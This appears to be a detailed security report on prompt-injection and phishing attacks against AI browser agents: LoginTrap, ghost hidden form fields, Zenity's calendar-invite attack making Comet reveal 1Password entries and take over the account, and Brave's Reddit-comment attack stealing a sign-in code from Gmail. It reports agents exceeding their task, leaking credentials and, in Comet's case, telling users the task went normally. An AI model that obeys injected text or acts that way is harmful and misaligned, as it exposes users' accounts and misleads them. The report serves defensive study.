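The researchers tried defences in the task instruction, the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and a supervisor for its actions. *LoginTrap* concludes that these "reduce but do not eliminate" leakage, but its main text gives no separate rate for any of them, so it is unclear whether one nearly worked or all were weak. The results suggest that an agent should check whether the user's task needs a login at all, as well as whether the page looks suspicious. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), a study of social engineering against web agents, proposes a similar module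 called Supervisor, which checks that the page's context is consistent with the intended goal before the agent acts.

Such a check can block legitimate logins, which the LoginTrap experiment does not measure. Many genuine sites show visitors a login popup, and some tasks need an account. An agent that refused every login would score perfectly against LoginTrap but could not log in to change a booking.

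### What a copied page can show about live sites

Copying real pages makes the test more realistic than inventing simple ones, because the agents had to deal with the text and layout of actual travel and shopping pages. They accepted the false login on all five kinds of site, which is good evidence that the extra context on a realistic page does not by itself protect an agent.

Each test put the agent directly on the copied page, so the result doesn't show that 86% of agents on the live web would give up their data. A real attacker has to bring the agent to the page through a link, an advertisement or a search result, and keep the page online long enough for that to happen. The attacker in the experiment controls the copy and not the original, so the experiment doesn't show that a stranger could add the popup to the genuine site. The researchers left out pages they could not copy reliably,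 which may have removed some of the more complicated sites.

The researchers hosted the copies and the login pages in a local test environment, so the agents saw neither the genuine site's address nor a typical phishing address. The results therefore also don't show how closely an agent would check the address if it were the only sign of a false site.

Tests on other cloned websites have produced lower success rates. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* tested six models on copies of Gmail, Amazon, LinkedIn and three other sites. Its injections diverted the agents in 25% of cases on average, and in 43% for the most vulnerable model. This average is not directly comparable with LoginTrap's 86%, because the models, attacks and measures of success differ. But false buttons in the benchmark worked more than three times as often as false links, and LoginTrap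 used a button with text that the researchers had tailored to each page and screened. The 86% is best read as the success rate of a well-prepared attack on the four models LoginTrap tested.

### Ghost fields: leakage without an injection

Both the GitHub text and the LoginTrap popup tried to change what the agent was doing. *AI, Fill This Form* (dos Santos, Terada and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Ghost Field Exfiltration, which changes only the form, without changing the agent's task. The user sees a form with one box for an email address and a submit button. The attacker hides other fields on the page by making them almost transparent, shrinking them to nothing or placing them behind something else. An agent that reads the DOM finds these fields along with the visible one, and if the user has asked it to fill in the form, it may fill in all of them.

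Browser autofill can fill hidden fields too, as Lin and colleagues found, but only with the kinds of data it stores. An agent can enter anything the user has told it or that it has read during the session, and it chooses what to enter by interpreting the field's label.

The researchers used AI to generate 100 pages, four for each combination of five kinds of site and five kinds of data. They tested each page by hand once with each of three models in Claude for Chrome, with the extension set to act without asking the user for permission. The researchers received all the hidden data in 64% of runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, 27% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 19% with Claude Opus 4.6.

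The kind of data made a large difference, as the rates of full leakage show:

| Model | Identity details | Details about work | Location | Infrastructure secrets | Cryptocurrency and other Web3 assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 pages, so small differences mean little, but the gap between personal details and secrets is too wide to be chance. Dos Santos and colleagues conclude that the models recognised certain kinds of sensitive data, such as API keys (passwords for programs), but did not detect that the fields were hidden. If they had, they should also have treated a hidden field for a home address as suspicious.

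The experiment had no separate category for ordinary website passwords. The two stronger models might have guarded them as they guarded the other secrets. But a safeguard that depends on noticing data in an unusual place, such as a password in a hidden field of a newsletter form, would not help much against a false login page, where a password is expected.

Leakage also depended on how the user supplied the data. In a third of the runs, the user pasted it into the chat. In the others, the agent had to take it from an open PDF or a web page. With pasted data, full leakage was 45% for Sonnet 4.6 and 39% for Opus 4.6, compared with less than 12% with either of the other methods. Haiku 4.5 leaked at similar rates with all three methods. The researchers suggest that a model may treat pasted data as already approved for the form. Users who paste a password into their instructions might run the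 same risk, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

The proposed defence compares the fields in the DOM with those visible on the page before submission and flags any that the user can't see. It would not have to judge the data or the purpose of the form. The researchers have not built or tested it. Ordinary sites also use hidden fields, so the check would need a way to avoid constant false alarms.

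### A separate agent for passwords

A developer could keep passwords away from an agent that reads untrusted pages by giving them to a second agent with no other job. Malla and Siby (2026) tested a system built this way in *From Monoliths to Swarms*. A dispatcher passed the user's request to specialist agents for shopping, social media and other areas. When one of them needed a login, it asked a credential manager, the only agent with access to the saved passwords. For comparison, the researchers gave a single agent the same task and tools.

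Chrome's origin check did not apply to the passwords, although they came from the profile of a real Chrome browser. A tool read the saved logins from the profile, decrypted them and returned them to the agent. The agent, rather than Chrome, then typed them into the page, so it could use them on any site, just as if the user had written them into the instructions.

In Malla and Siby's test, Vault Mirage, the user asked the system to reply to an email and visit the link in it. The link led to a page that looked like an Amazon login but was on an unrelated shopping domain. The user had a saved Amazon password. The system reached the fake page in all 288 runs, and in 241 of them the attacker received the complete username and password.

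| Model | Complete login leaked, single agent | Complete login leaked, several agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 69% |

The dedicated credential agent did not reliably reduce leakage. With GPT-5.2, the password leaked in three fewer of 36 runs. With GPT-5.4, the only model that usually resisted as a single agent, dividing the work made leaks about six times as common.

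Malla and Siby attribute this to information lost as agents hand tasks to one another. The social media agent reads the email and passes on a product link. The shopping agent opens it, sees an Amazon login and asks for the Amazon password. The credential manager then receives a request from another agent that looks routine and doesn't mention the suspicious email. However, the experiment changed the whole division of labour at once, so it can't separate the effect of the credential manager from that of the other handovers.

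The researchers then added security rules to every agent's instructions. Leakage in the multi-agent system fell from 100% to 75% with GPT-5.2 and from 92% to 58% with GPT-5.4, but hardly changed with the Claude models. The credential manager was instructed never to reveal a password outside the intended field and to check its full context before filling one in. The published rules did not require it to compare the page's domain with the domain of the saved login, although the agent that handled files had to verify the domain before an upload. A more specific rule for passwords might have worked better, but a model would still have had to follow it.

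An option that made the agents plan their reasoning before acting was no more reliable. It lowered leakage for GPT-5.4 in the multi-agent system from 92% to 58%, but raised it for the single agent from 0% to 33%.

In another of their tests, the attacker tried to steal session data, which keeps an account logged in, instead of a password. A shop's checkout failed, and the user had told the system to look online for a fix and apply it. A planted forum post recommended saving the shop's session data to a file and uploading it to a repair service run by the attacker. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the data leaked in 58% of multi-agent runs and 6% of single-agent runs. With GPT-5.2, it leaked in 47% of multi-agent runs and 75% of single-agent runs. Many of the attacks on the GPT multi-agent systems failed because an agent wrongly concluded that it lacked a tool, so those failures don't show that the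 systems were more secure. The test shop also provided its session data in a convenient file, which made the theft easier than it would be on most real sites.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned the user about the attack in 94% of these runs. The data leaked in 32% of all its runs, so the agent must have both leaked the data and warned about it in many of them. The same model leaked the password to the fake Amazon login in 71 of 72 runs and never gave a warning. In the ghost-field experiment, it did not fully leak infrastructure secrets on any of the 20 pages requesting them. The three experiments are only loosely comparable because they used different software and tasks, but the results would fit the explanation that the model reacts to requests that look strange and not to an ordinary login page.

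### The agent's judgement in place of origin matching

In five of the 288 runs with the fake Amazon login, an agent noticed that the page's title did not match its address. It reported the mismatch but did not warn of phishing. In three of the five runs, the agent still leaked the password. It looked for a saved login for the domain in the address, found none, then searched for Amazon and submitted the login it found.

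A password manager that matches origins does the same lookup and stops after the first step. The Amazon logo, the email and the user's wish to finish the task don't affect the result. It also won't fill in the password when a company moves its genuine login page to a new domain. A person or an agent can work out that the new page is genuine and enter the password manually. But an agent with that freedom has to judge each unfamiliar site correctly, using information that the site's owner may have written to mislead it.

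## Comet and the 1Password vault

In autumn 2025, researchers at Zenity Labs, part of the security company Zenity, found a way to get saved passwords through Perplexity's Comet browser. They steered Comet to 1Password's own website, where users can view everything in their vault. Origin matching could not block this because it needed no fake login page. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes two attacks, which the researchers reported to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025. In one, Comet sent the attacker a username and password from the vault. In the other, it gave the attacker what was needed to take over the 1Password account.

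1Password made its extension available in Comet about seven weeks before that report. Srinivas (2025), in *1Password now available in Comet, the AI-powered browser by Perplexity*, promised that raw passwords would never enter the language model's context, because the extension would fill them in, and only after the user took an explicit action. That promise concerns login forms, but a user can also display a password as ordinary text on the vault's website, and an agent that reads the page then has the password in its context.

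### From a meeting invitation to a stored password

The attacker sends the user a calendar invitation. The top of the description contains ordinary meeting details, and the attacker's instructions are further down, where the user is unlikely to look. The user asks Comet for help with the meeting. Comet reads the whole description and, through indirect prompt injection, treats the attacker's steps as part of the job. It then does the following:

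1. It opens 1Password's website. The extension is already unlocked, so it signs the user in automatically.
2. It searches the vault, opens an entry and uses the page's own control to reveal the password.
3. It opens a web address on the attacker's server, with the username and password written into the address.
4. It goes back to the calendar and reports that it has finished the task.

A web address can carry data after the host name, and many search sites receive queries this way. The server receives the full address and can record it, so if the address contains the password, opening the page is enough to deliver it. The browser handles this as a normal page load and doesn't ask for permission.

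Comet did not read masked password fields in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's later tests, but this does not protect passwords on a page with a button that unmasks them.

Zenity Labs call the attack "zero-click" because the user never clicks on anything malicious. But the user must ask Comet to deal with the invitation and, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities*, must also accept it. Comet then works in a side panel while the user still sees the calendar, so much less is visible on screen than in the City-Explorer demonstration.

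The evidence is a video and a written account of both attacks. Zenity Labs do not report how many attempts they made or how often the attacks succeeded. They chose a calendar because people often delegate meetings to an assistant, and they expect emails, shared documents and web pages to work as well.

### Why the vault opened without a password

Signing in to 1Password on a new device requires an email address, an account password and a long code called the Secret Key. The user had already signed in on the browser Comet was using, and the 1Password extension was unlocked. By default, an unlocked extension also signed the user in to 1Password.com.

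In an advisory about a separate problem, 1Password explains how automatic sign-in works. The sign-in page requests authentication details from the extension through the browser's messaging system. The extension checks the page's host name and replies if it belongs to 1Password. This check keeps other websites out but does not detect whether a person or an agent opened the page, so the extension treated Comet's visit as the user's.

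In the configuration Zenity Labs tested, the extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default, so a user who entered the account password in the morning could leave the vault available to Comet for most of a working day.

1Password lets companies offer their staff three presets for locking the password manager. "Balanced" keeps it unlocked for up to eight hours on Mac and Windows and up to ten minutes on a phone. "Strict" locks it whenever it is not in use, and "Convenient" ties it to the device's lock. The browser extension has its own settings for locking when the computer sleeps or after a period without keyboard, mouse or trackpad activity, and it always locks when the browser quits. An idle timer might stop an agent that works while the user is away, if the agent's clicks do not count as activity, but it would not help while the user is typing in another window.

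### How the attacker took over the account

The takeover started with the same kind of invitation, but with different instructions. Comet opened the account settings and began a password change. 1Password required the current password, and the extension filled it in. Comet then set a new password that the attacker had chosen.

After the change, 1Password prompted the user to download a new Emergency Kit, a document with the details needed to get back into the account. Comet took the email address and the Secret Key from it and sent them out in a web address, as it had with the stored password. The attacker now had all three things required to sign in on another device and access every login, note and recovery code in the vault.

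Comet again told the user that the task had gone normally. The user might still discover the takeover sooner than the theft of a single entry, because 1Password is supposed to ask users to sign in to the extension again after a password change. Brandon's *1Password in the browser beta* lists a later fix for cases where that request failed to appear. But by the time the user saw the request, the old password would no longer work.

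### What the Secret Key is for

The Secret Key has 34 letters and numbers. 1Password's software creates it on the user's device, and the company keeps no copy. The software combines the Secret Key with the account password to make the key that encrypts the vault.

The Secret Key's main purpose is to protect users if someone steals the data on 1Password's servers. *Account password and Secret Key*, a chapter of 1Password's security white paper, imagines such a thief, called Oscar. He has an encrypted copy of the user's private key. If only the account password protected it, he could guess passwords on his own computers until one worked.

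1Password estimates that an account password has about 40 bits of entropy on average, equivalent to a random choice among 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possibilities. An attacker testing a million passwords a second would try them all in about 13 days. 1Password deliberately slows each guess by requiring a lot of computation, but acknowledges that this only delays an attacker. The Secret Key adds 128 bits. At the same speed, testing every possible key with one password would take about 10²⁵ years.

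The Secret Key also stops someone who has learned the account password, for example through phishing, from signing in on a new device. In both situations the attacker does not have access to the user's devices. According to 1Password, the account password protects data on the user's devices, and the Secret Key protects it elsewhere. To save users from typing the key each time, 1Password stores it in the apps and browsers where they have already signed in.

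Comet was working in one of those browsers, so it could open the vault and read an entry without seeing the Secret Key. The attacker needed the key only to get in from another device. 1Password showed it to Comet because account holders sometimes need a new copy of their Emergency Kit.

### How autofill defeated re-authentication

Many services ask logged-in users to re-enter their password before a sensitive change, which is called re-authentication. It is meant for situations such as a laptop left open in a library, where a stranger can read what is on the screen but cannot lock the owner out of the account without the password.

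1Password prompted Comet for the current password. The extension supplied the correct one, so the password change went ahead. Any browser with an unlocked extension and that password in the vault could pass this check, so passing it did not show that the account holder was present.

The extension followed its usual rules. The page was on 1Password's domain, so the saved login matched. 1Password also requires the user's input before it fills in anything, even when only one login fits. In the takeover, Comet apparently provided that input, so the extension treated an agent's action as the user's. The takeover doesn't show whether an agent's click lifts Chrome's own protection of autofilled passwords, because Comet only had to submit the password to the site, not read it from the field.

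1Password treats filling as the security boundary of autofill, so an item's safety becomes the user's responsibility once they decide to fill it in. In Zenity's demonstration, the user had decided only to get help with a meeting, not to fill in an item.

The extension can fill in the account password only if the vault contains it. If the user had memorised the password and never saved it, the field would have stayed empty and the takeover would probably have stopped there. If the password is in the vault, switching off autofill may not be enough, because the agent could open that entry and read it like any other.

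The problem extends beyond password managers' own accounts to any website that asks only for the current password, if the manager has saved that password and an agent can get the manager to fill it in. A more reliable check would require something the agent cannot get from the browser or the vault, such as a fingerprint or a hardware key.

### Second factors and company single sign-on

According to Zenity Labs, a second factor on the 1Password account would have prevented the attacker from signing in, even with the new password and the Secret Key. Comet could still have changed the password, and the user might then have needed help to get back in. The second factor also protects the account only if the attacker cannot obtain it, which is less certain if the user keeps its codes in the same vault.

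With company single sign-on, employees unlock 1Password through their employer's login system. Zenity Labs write that an employee with this kind of account could not have reset the password without an administrator's approval, so Comet could not have either. These accounts also have no Emergency Kit, according to 1Password's *Find your Secret Key or Setup Code*.

Neither measure protects entries in a vault that is already open. The table combines Zenity Labs' assessments with inferences from the attack steps. Zenity Labs does not report testing each measure separately.

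| Measure | Theft of a stored password | Takeover of the 1Password account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second factor on the 1Password account | Not stopped | The password can change, but the attacker cannot sign in |
| Company single sign-on | Not stopped | Stopped at the password change |
| Extension locked | Stopped, unless the vault's website is already open | Stopped, unless the vault's website is already open |
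| Automatic sign-in off and confirmation before filling on | Stopped, unless the vault's website is already open | Stopped, unless the vault's website is already open |
| Comet's agent blocked on 1Password's site | Stopped | Stopped |

1Password policies let business administrators require a second factor, shorten the unlock period, prevent automatic sign-in to 1Password.com and stop staff from downloading Emergency Kits. Administrators can also control whether staff must confirm each fill, although that policy does not yet apply in Firefox.

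### Three accounts of what went wrong

Zenity Labs maintains that the attacks required no software vulnerability. Comet used its intended abilities in a session the user had opened, and the fault lay in letting untrusted text direct those abilities.

Zenity's press release of 3 March 2026 used different language, announcing a "family of critical vulnerabilities" in AI browsers under the name PleaseFix (Zenity, 2026). Michael Bargury, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, called the problem "an inherent vulnerability in agentic systems" and denied that it was a bug. The two descriptions are compatible if "vulnerability" includes a dangerous design as well as a coding error. The distinction matters because a developer can patch a coding error, whereas this problem can return whenever an attacker finds new wording that the agent follows.

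1Password investigated and concluded on 24 November 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its product. Hall and Sen (2026) call it an "ecosystem-level risk" in the company's advisory of 30 January 2026, *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension*. They write that nobody had broken 1Password's encryption or bypassed its controls, and that an agent could do only what a signed-in user could do.

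Hall and Sen point out that the 1Password extension handles one item at a time and has no command to export everything. This limits an agent confined to the extension, but it matters much less once the attacker can sign in to the whole account. The advisory acknowledges that an agent could view entries and change account settings, but it does not mention the password change or the loss of the Secret Key.

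1Password also had some control over the risk it attributed to the ecosystem. It had chosen to sign users in to the vault's website automatically, and it could change that without waiting for AI browsers to become resistant to prompt injection.

Perplexity acknowledged the problem on 4 December 2025 and had made three changes by 13 February 2026. It improved Comet's detection of injections like the one in the invitation, tightened the agent's confirmation requirements for sensitive actions, and let users block the agent on chosen websites. Zenity Labs consider the block the strongest of these because it works even if an injection misleads the model. But users had to block each site themselves, including 1Password. Zenity Labs do not consider detection or confirmation requests reliable in the long run, for much the same reasons that Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave.

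Some independent evidence suggests that Comet had become more cautious by early 2026. In Zenity's attack, Comet set a new account password, but in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests it would not type passwords. Perplexity was working on its fix at the time, but the attack and the tests differed too much to show that the fix caused the change.

CyberScoop reported a fix in February, but The Decoder noted in March that the default configuration was still vulnerable. Perplexity had changed Comet's behaviour for all users, but the protections that did not depend on the agent's judgement were still off by default.

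### The two settings in 1Password

Zenity Labs recommend two 1Password settings and say that together they would have made the attack impossible. The first turns off automatic sign-in to 1Password.com. 1Password added this setting in version 8.11.22 of the extension, which *December 2025 at 1Password*, by 1P_SimonH, lists among that month's changes. The second, "Ask before filling", makes the extension ask for approval before it fills in a login.

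Each setting covers a gap in the other. If the user only turned off automatic sign-in, Comet would reach 1Password's login page, where the extension could fill in the account password if the user had saved it. 1Password also submits login forms automatically by default, so one fill could complete the login. If the user only turned on "Ask before filling", automatic sign-in would open the vault without filling in a form, so 1Password would not ask for approval. Even together, the settings would not protect a vault that the user had already opened in another tab, because the website has a separate timer for open vaults.

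1Password's *Manage autofill confirmation prompts* presents "Ask before filling" mainly as a defence against clickjacking, in which a deceptive page tricks a person into clicking something they did not mean to. A website cannot hide the prompt, and Zenity Labs add that the agent cannot see it, so it is also useful against an agent if the person reads it before approving. Some legitimate sites block pop-up alerts, and on those sites the user has to start autofill from the extension or with a keyboard shortcut.

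By default, 1Password does not ask before filling in a login. It always asks before filling in a credit card. Hall and Sen write that it must also ask before filling in contact details, but 1Password's support page on autofill security describes that prompt as optional.

### Automatic sign-in in 2026

Later in 2026, 1Password published an undated advisory about a different weakness in automatic sign-in, which the researcher Guy Fischman had reported. The extension would send authentication details to any page on a 1Password host name, including test sites and subdomains with no login page. Some of those host names carried marketing content on other companies' platforms. An attacker who had broken into one of these platforms could have used a page there to request the details from the extension.

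1Password describes the attack as hypothetical and found no sign that anyone had compromised such a site. Fischman demonstrated it with content in an environment he controlled. Version 8.12.21 of the extension restricted the feature to the pages that handle sign-in, and 1Password added a second check on its servers. The company released version 8.12.24 on 16 June 2026, so the fix had probably reached users by then.

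The correction would not have stopped Zenity's attack, because Comet opened the right page on the attacker's behalf, whereas Fischman's scenario required the authentication details to go to the wrong one.

A larger change followed in July, when automatic sign-in disappeared from 1Password's settings. In *'Unlock 1Password.com using the extension' function missing*, hegguardo (2026) asked why on the company's forum. An employee replied on 28 July that the company had temporarily disabled the feature to "complete some additional work behind the scenes", and that users would have to unlock the website manually. The company's support team had told hegguardo that it was adding safeguards and hoped to bring the feature back. Neither the employee nor the support team connected the decision to Zenity's report or Fischman's.

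On 11 August, *1Password in the browser 8.12.32* (1P_SimonH, 2026) announced that the extension would prevent automatic sign-in to 1Password.com during an "Agentic Mode" session. The same release introduced 1Password for Claude, which fills in logins for Anthropic's agent. The block may therefore apply only to agents that 1Password recognises, and it is unclear whether Comet is one of them. The extension also began to block users from pasting their Secret Key into websites. That helps against phishing, but Comet sent the key out by opening an address, without pasting it into a form.

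The beta release notes from version 8.12.34 to 8.12.48 announce no return of automatic sign-in. The settings that mattered in the demonstration have therefore changed unevenly:

| Setting | When Zenity Labs tested it | Latest documented state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic sign-in to 1Password.com | On by default | Temporarily disabled by 1Password since July 2026 |
| Time the extension stays unlocked | Up to eight hours by default | Up to eight hours in the "Balanced" preset; current default unclear |
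| Confirmation before filling in a login | Off by default | Still optional |
| Comet's agent on 1Password's website | Allowed | Allowed unless blocked, as of March 2026 |

With automatic sign-in disabled, an unlocked extension no longer signs the user in to the vault's website. An agent could get in only if the user had already signed in there or if it got the extension to fill in a saved account password. Once the agent was inside, being asked for the current password would still be a weak barrier if the extension could fill in that password.

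## Comet and the emailed sign-in code

To take over the 1Password account, Comet needed the account's current password, which the extension supplied. Many websites let people sign in without a password by emailing them a one-time code or a sign-in link. Anyone who enters the code or opens the link gets into the account. In July 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that a comment on Reddit could make Comet fetch such a code from the user's Gmail and post it where the attacker could read it.

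### How control of a mailbox becomes proof of identity

Someone who has forgotten a password usually proves who they are by showing that they control a mailbox. They enter an email address or username in a "forgot password" form, and the service sends a secret to the email address it has on file. The secret is either a short code or a long random string inside a link. Returning it shows that the user can read the mailbox.

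OWASP's *Forgot Password Cheat Sheet*, advice for web developers from a non-profit security foundation, describes how to make this exchange safe. The code or link should be random, work only once and expire. The form should show the same message whether or not an address belongs to an account, so that strangers can't use it to find out who has an account. After a reset, the service should email the user a notice and either end all existing sessions or offer to do so.

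OWASP lets developers decide how long a code stays valid. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards institute NIST writes for federal agencies, allow a recovery code to stay valid for at most 10 minutes if the service sends it by text message or phone call, and at most 24 hours if it sends it by email.

The guidelines also specify how much a single code can unlock. If an account has only a password, one recovery code is enough. If it supports two-factor login, the user needs one of the following:

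- two recovery codes obtained by different methods
- one recovery code and another credential that still works
- a repeat of the identity check from enrolment, if there was one

After any recovery, the service must notify the user at every non-postal notification address on file. If the only such address is the one that received the code, the service must also send a letter to the user's postal address, presumably because an intruder in the user's email account could hide an emailed warning.

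Some services use the same exchange for ordinary logins, emailing a code or sign-in link each time, so the user may never need a password. NIST's guidelines don't allow emailed sign-in codes, though they do allow emailed codes for account recovery and for confirming a new address. Private companies don't have to follow the guidelines, and Perplexity sent sign-in codes by email. A reset code and a sign-in code can both open an account, but only the reset changes the password, a change the user will eventually notice.

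NIST's rules for codes sent to phones and apps allow the code to arrive on the same device that the user is logging in from, provided that the device does not leak information between the two channels "without the claimant's participation". A browser agent that can read messages and fill in forms can easily break this condition by copying the code from one channel to the other while the user does nothing.

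An attacker can use an agent to exploit email-based account recovery. The agent can send the attacker a code from the user's mailbox, or change the account's email address so that later codes go to the attacker.

### Passing on a code from the user's mailbox

To pass on a code, the agent needs a logged-in session at the user's email provider, but not at the service under attack, because recovery forms are meant for people who are logged out. Either the agent or the attacker requests the code. The agent then reads it and gets it to the attacker before it expires. Brave's attack on Comet worked this way, as did the takeovers of Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts described in Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*.

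Re-authentication offers little protection here. The service can't ask for the current password, because the code replaces it. The email provider could require a fingerprint before showing a message that contains a code, much as NIST recommends that a locked phone hide authentication codes. But a mailbox open in a browser tab usually has no such lock.

A waiting period would help more, because if a reset took effect only after a day, the user could see the message and object. NIST says recovery may involve "extended waiting times", but it doesn't require a delay after an emailed code. A short code lifetime is no substitute, because an agent may need only minutes to read a code and pass it on.

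Any notice about the reset is likely to reach the same mailbox after the attacker is in the account, and the agent may read it as well as the user. OWASP's *General Authenticator Security*, part of an older edition of its security checklist, recommends push notifications over email. A push notification to the user's phone would be harder for a browser agent to intercept. The checklist also calls for notices about logins from unknown or risky locations, which would cover an attacker who signs in with an emailed code and changes nothing.

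Ending all existing sessions after a reset is meant to remove an intruder. In this attack the intruder performs the reset, so the measure logs out the real user instead, which at least gives them a sign that something is wrong.

The best protection is a second proof of identity that the agent can't reach. A code sent to a trusted friend, which NIST also permits, never enters the user's mailbox, and neither does a recovery code printed and kept in a drawer. OWASP suggests keeping such codes in a password manager, but an agent that can open the vault could read them. NIST's option of one code plus another working credential has a similar weakness, because that credential may be the account's password, which the browser may be ready to fill in.

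### Changing the recovery address

An agent can also take over an account without access to the user's mailbox, if the user is logged in to the account. It opens the settings and replaces the recovery address with the attacker's. The attacker can then fill in the "forgot password" form from another computer, even days later, and the service will send the code to the new address. OWASP's *Implement Digital Identity* advises sending reset emails only to an address registered in advance, but after the change the attacker's address is the registered one.

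Re-authentication can prevent this attack, but a site must require it for changes to the email address as well as the password. If the site asks for the current password before a password change but not before an address change, an intruder can change the address and then reset the password by email.

Official advice differs on whether users must log in again before changing account details. OWASP's *Defenses Against Session Management Exploits*, from the same older checklist, accepts "a full, valid login session" as an alternative to re-authentication. An agent in the user's browser already has such a session. NIST is stricter about changing a phone number that receives login codes. It treats the change as adding a new credential, so the user must log in at the highest authentication level that the account supports or that the new credential will be used for, whichever is lower. Its rule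 for adding a recovery address requires a confirmation code but does not mention a fresh login. Even where a site requires the current password, a password manager may fill it in, as happened at 1Password.

The service sends the confirmation code to the new address. Entering the code shows that the person making the change can read mail there, which protects users who mistype their own address. But an attacker who supplied the address can read that mail too. The code arrives in the attacker's mailbox while the open session is in the user's browser, so the attack is harder if the service accepts the code only in that session than if it sends a link anyone can open.

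A message to the old address is much more useful here than when the agent passes on a code, because the attacker may have no access to the old mailbox. OWASP's *Top 10 2007 A7* (2007) recommends sending the message before the change takes effect, while the later checklist asks for a notice afterwards. An advance warning with a waiting period lets the user cancel the change, whereas a user who is told afterwards has to recover the account before the attacker uses it. A service could also require approval from the old address, which would stop an agent that has no access to that mailbox. But if Gmail is open in the same browser, the agent might approve the change itself.

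There appears to be no public demonstration of a browser agent taking over an account by changing its recovery address. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a study of ways to detect injections against web agents, uses such a takeover to illustrate an attack that needs several steps, but does not show that an agent has carried it out. In the example, the agent opens a user's Reddit profile page and submits the attacker's email address, so verification codes go to the attacker. The nearest documented case is the 1Password takeover, in which Comet changed the password inside an open account but not the email address.

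A related attack succeeded against real Instagram accounts in 2026, but it used the service's own AI system rather than a browser agent. According to CPO Magazine, attackers asked Meta's support chatbot to add a second email address to someone else's account. Instagram sent a confirmation code to that address, the attacker gave the code to the chatbot, and a password reset followed. The Obama White House account was among those compromised, according to The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot*. Meta said it had fixed the problem but did not disclose how many users were affected, according to Security Affairs' *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support*.

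The Instagram attackers gave their instructions to the chatbot directly and did not need anyone's logged-in session, so the case is weak evidence of how easily a browser agent would follow a planted instruction. It does show that a confirmation code gives the owner little protection, because Instagram confirmed that the new address worked, but nobody verified that the account's owner had asked for it.

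### From a Reddit comment to a sign-in code

Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe an attack that they found while comparing other companies' agents with the one Brave was developing. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and hides the instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user opens the page and clicks Comet's button for summarising it. Comet sends part of the page's text, including the hidden instructions, to its language model without separating it from the user's request. The model follows the instructions, and Comet does the following:

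1. It opens the user's account page at Perplexity and reads the email address there.
2. It goes to Perplexity's login page through a variant of the usual host name, enters the address and requests a one-time code.
3. It opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the code.
4. It posts the address and the code as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The user does nothing after clicking the summary button.

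The attack relied on the user being logged in to three services. Comet got the email address from the user's Perplexity account and the code from Gmail, and it presumably posted the reply from the user's Reddit account. Someone who uses Perplexity's browser to read Reddit could easily be logged in to all three.

An attacker who posts a public comment doesn't know who will read it, so Comet first had to find the user's email address. It read the address on a page that only the logged-in user could see. OWASP recommends that recovery forms give the same answer whether or not an address has an account. That doesn't prevent this attack, because Comet didn't have to guess which address had one.

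The variant host name also helped the attacker by letting Comet request a sign-in code while the user was already logged in to Perplexity. A site normally has no reason to send a code to someone who is logged in. But a browser sends a session cookie only to the host names it was set for. This restriction normally protects accounts, and NIST advises sites to keep the set of host names as small as practical. The variant name led to the same service, but the browser treated it as a different host, so the existing login did not apply.

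Perplexity could have blocked this step by redirecting the variant name to the usual one. But an attacker who knew the user's email address could have skipped this step, since anyone can request a code from their own computer. Comet would then have needed only to read the code and post it.

The takeover also seems to depend on Perplexity accepting the code from a different browser than the one that requested it. Tying each code to the requesting browser would stop an attacker from using a code posted on Reddit, unless the attacker had requested it. Chaikin and Sahib write that the attacker "can take over" the account with the address and the code, but their published steps end with the Reddit reply and don't show the attacker logging in.

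The attacker collected the code from a Reddit reply, so they didn't need a server. Comet visited only Perplexity, Gmail and Reddit, so a filter that looked for unfamiliar sites would have flagged nothing. A list of permitted sites would have had to include Reddit, because the user wanted a summary of a page there, but a list limited to Reddit would have kept Comet out of Gmail. Posting the code publicly was risky for the attacker, because anyone else reading the thread could have used it first, and the user could later find both the reply and an unexpected sign-in email.

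The evidence is a recorded demonstration with a written list of steps. Brave did not publish a success rate or the number of attempts. Chaikin and Sahib warn that similar instructions could make an agent visit a bank's website or extract saved passwords, but they demonstrated neither. Brave also had a commercial interest in finding faults in Comet, though this is less of a concern because Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability within two days.

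### Fixes that did not hold

The disclosure took less than a month, and Brave twice found that Perplexity had not fully fixed the problem.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 25 July | Brave discovered the vulnerability and reported it to Perplexity |
| 27 July | Perplexity acknowledged it and made a first fix |
| 28 July | Brave found the fix incomplete and sent more details |
| 11 August | Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication |
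| 13 August | Brave's final test suggested that the attack no longer worked |
| 20 August | Brave published its findings |
| After publication | Brave found that attacks of this kind could still work and reported the problem again |

Brave's account doesn't include what Perplexity changed or how the last report ended. The sequence is consistent with a fix that made Comet recognise certain instructions, which could pass one test and fail the next when the wording changed. It is also consistent with a fix that covered only some of the ways into the agent.

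Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, describes a later attack in which Brave used one of those other ways, hiding instructions in an image as text too faint for a person to see. When the user gave Comet a screenshot of the page and asked a question about it, Comet read the text. Following the instructions, it again went to the Perplexity account page to find the user's email address, and then to another website. A filter that examined only the text of web pages would have missed the hidden instructions. Instructions can also arrive in a calendar invitation, as they did in the attack by Zenity Labs.

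### Brave's four remedies

Chaikin and Sahib propose four changes that they believe could have prevented the attack. They do not report testing them, but the Reddit case gives some idea of how each would have performed.

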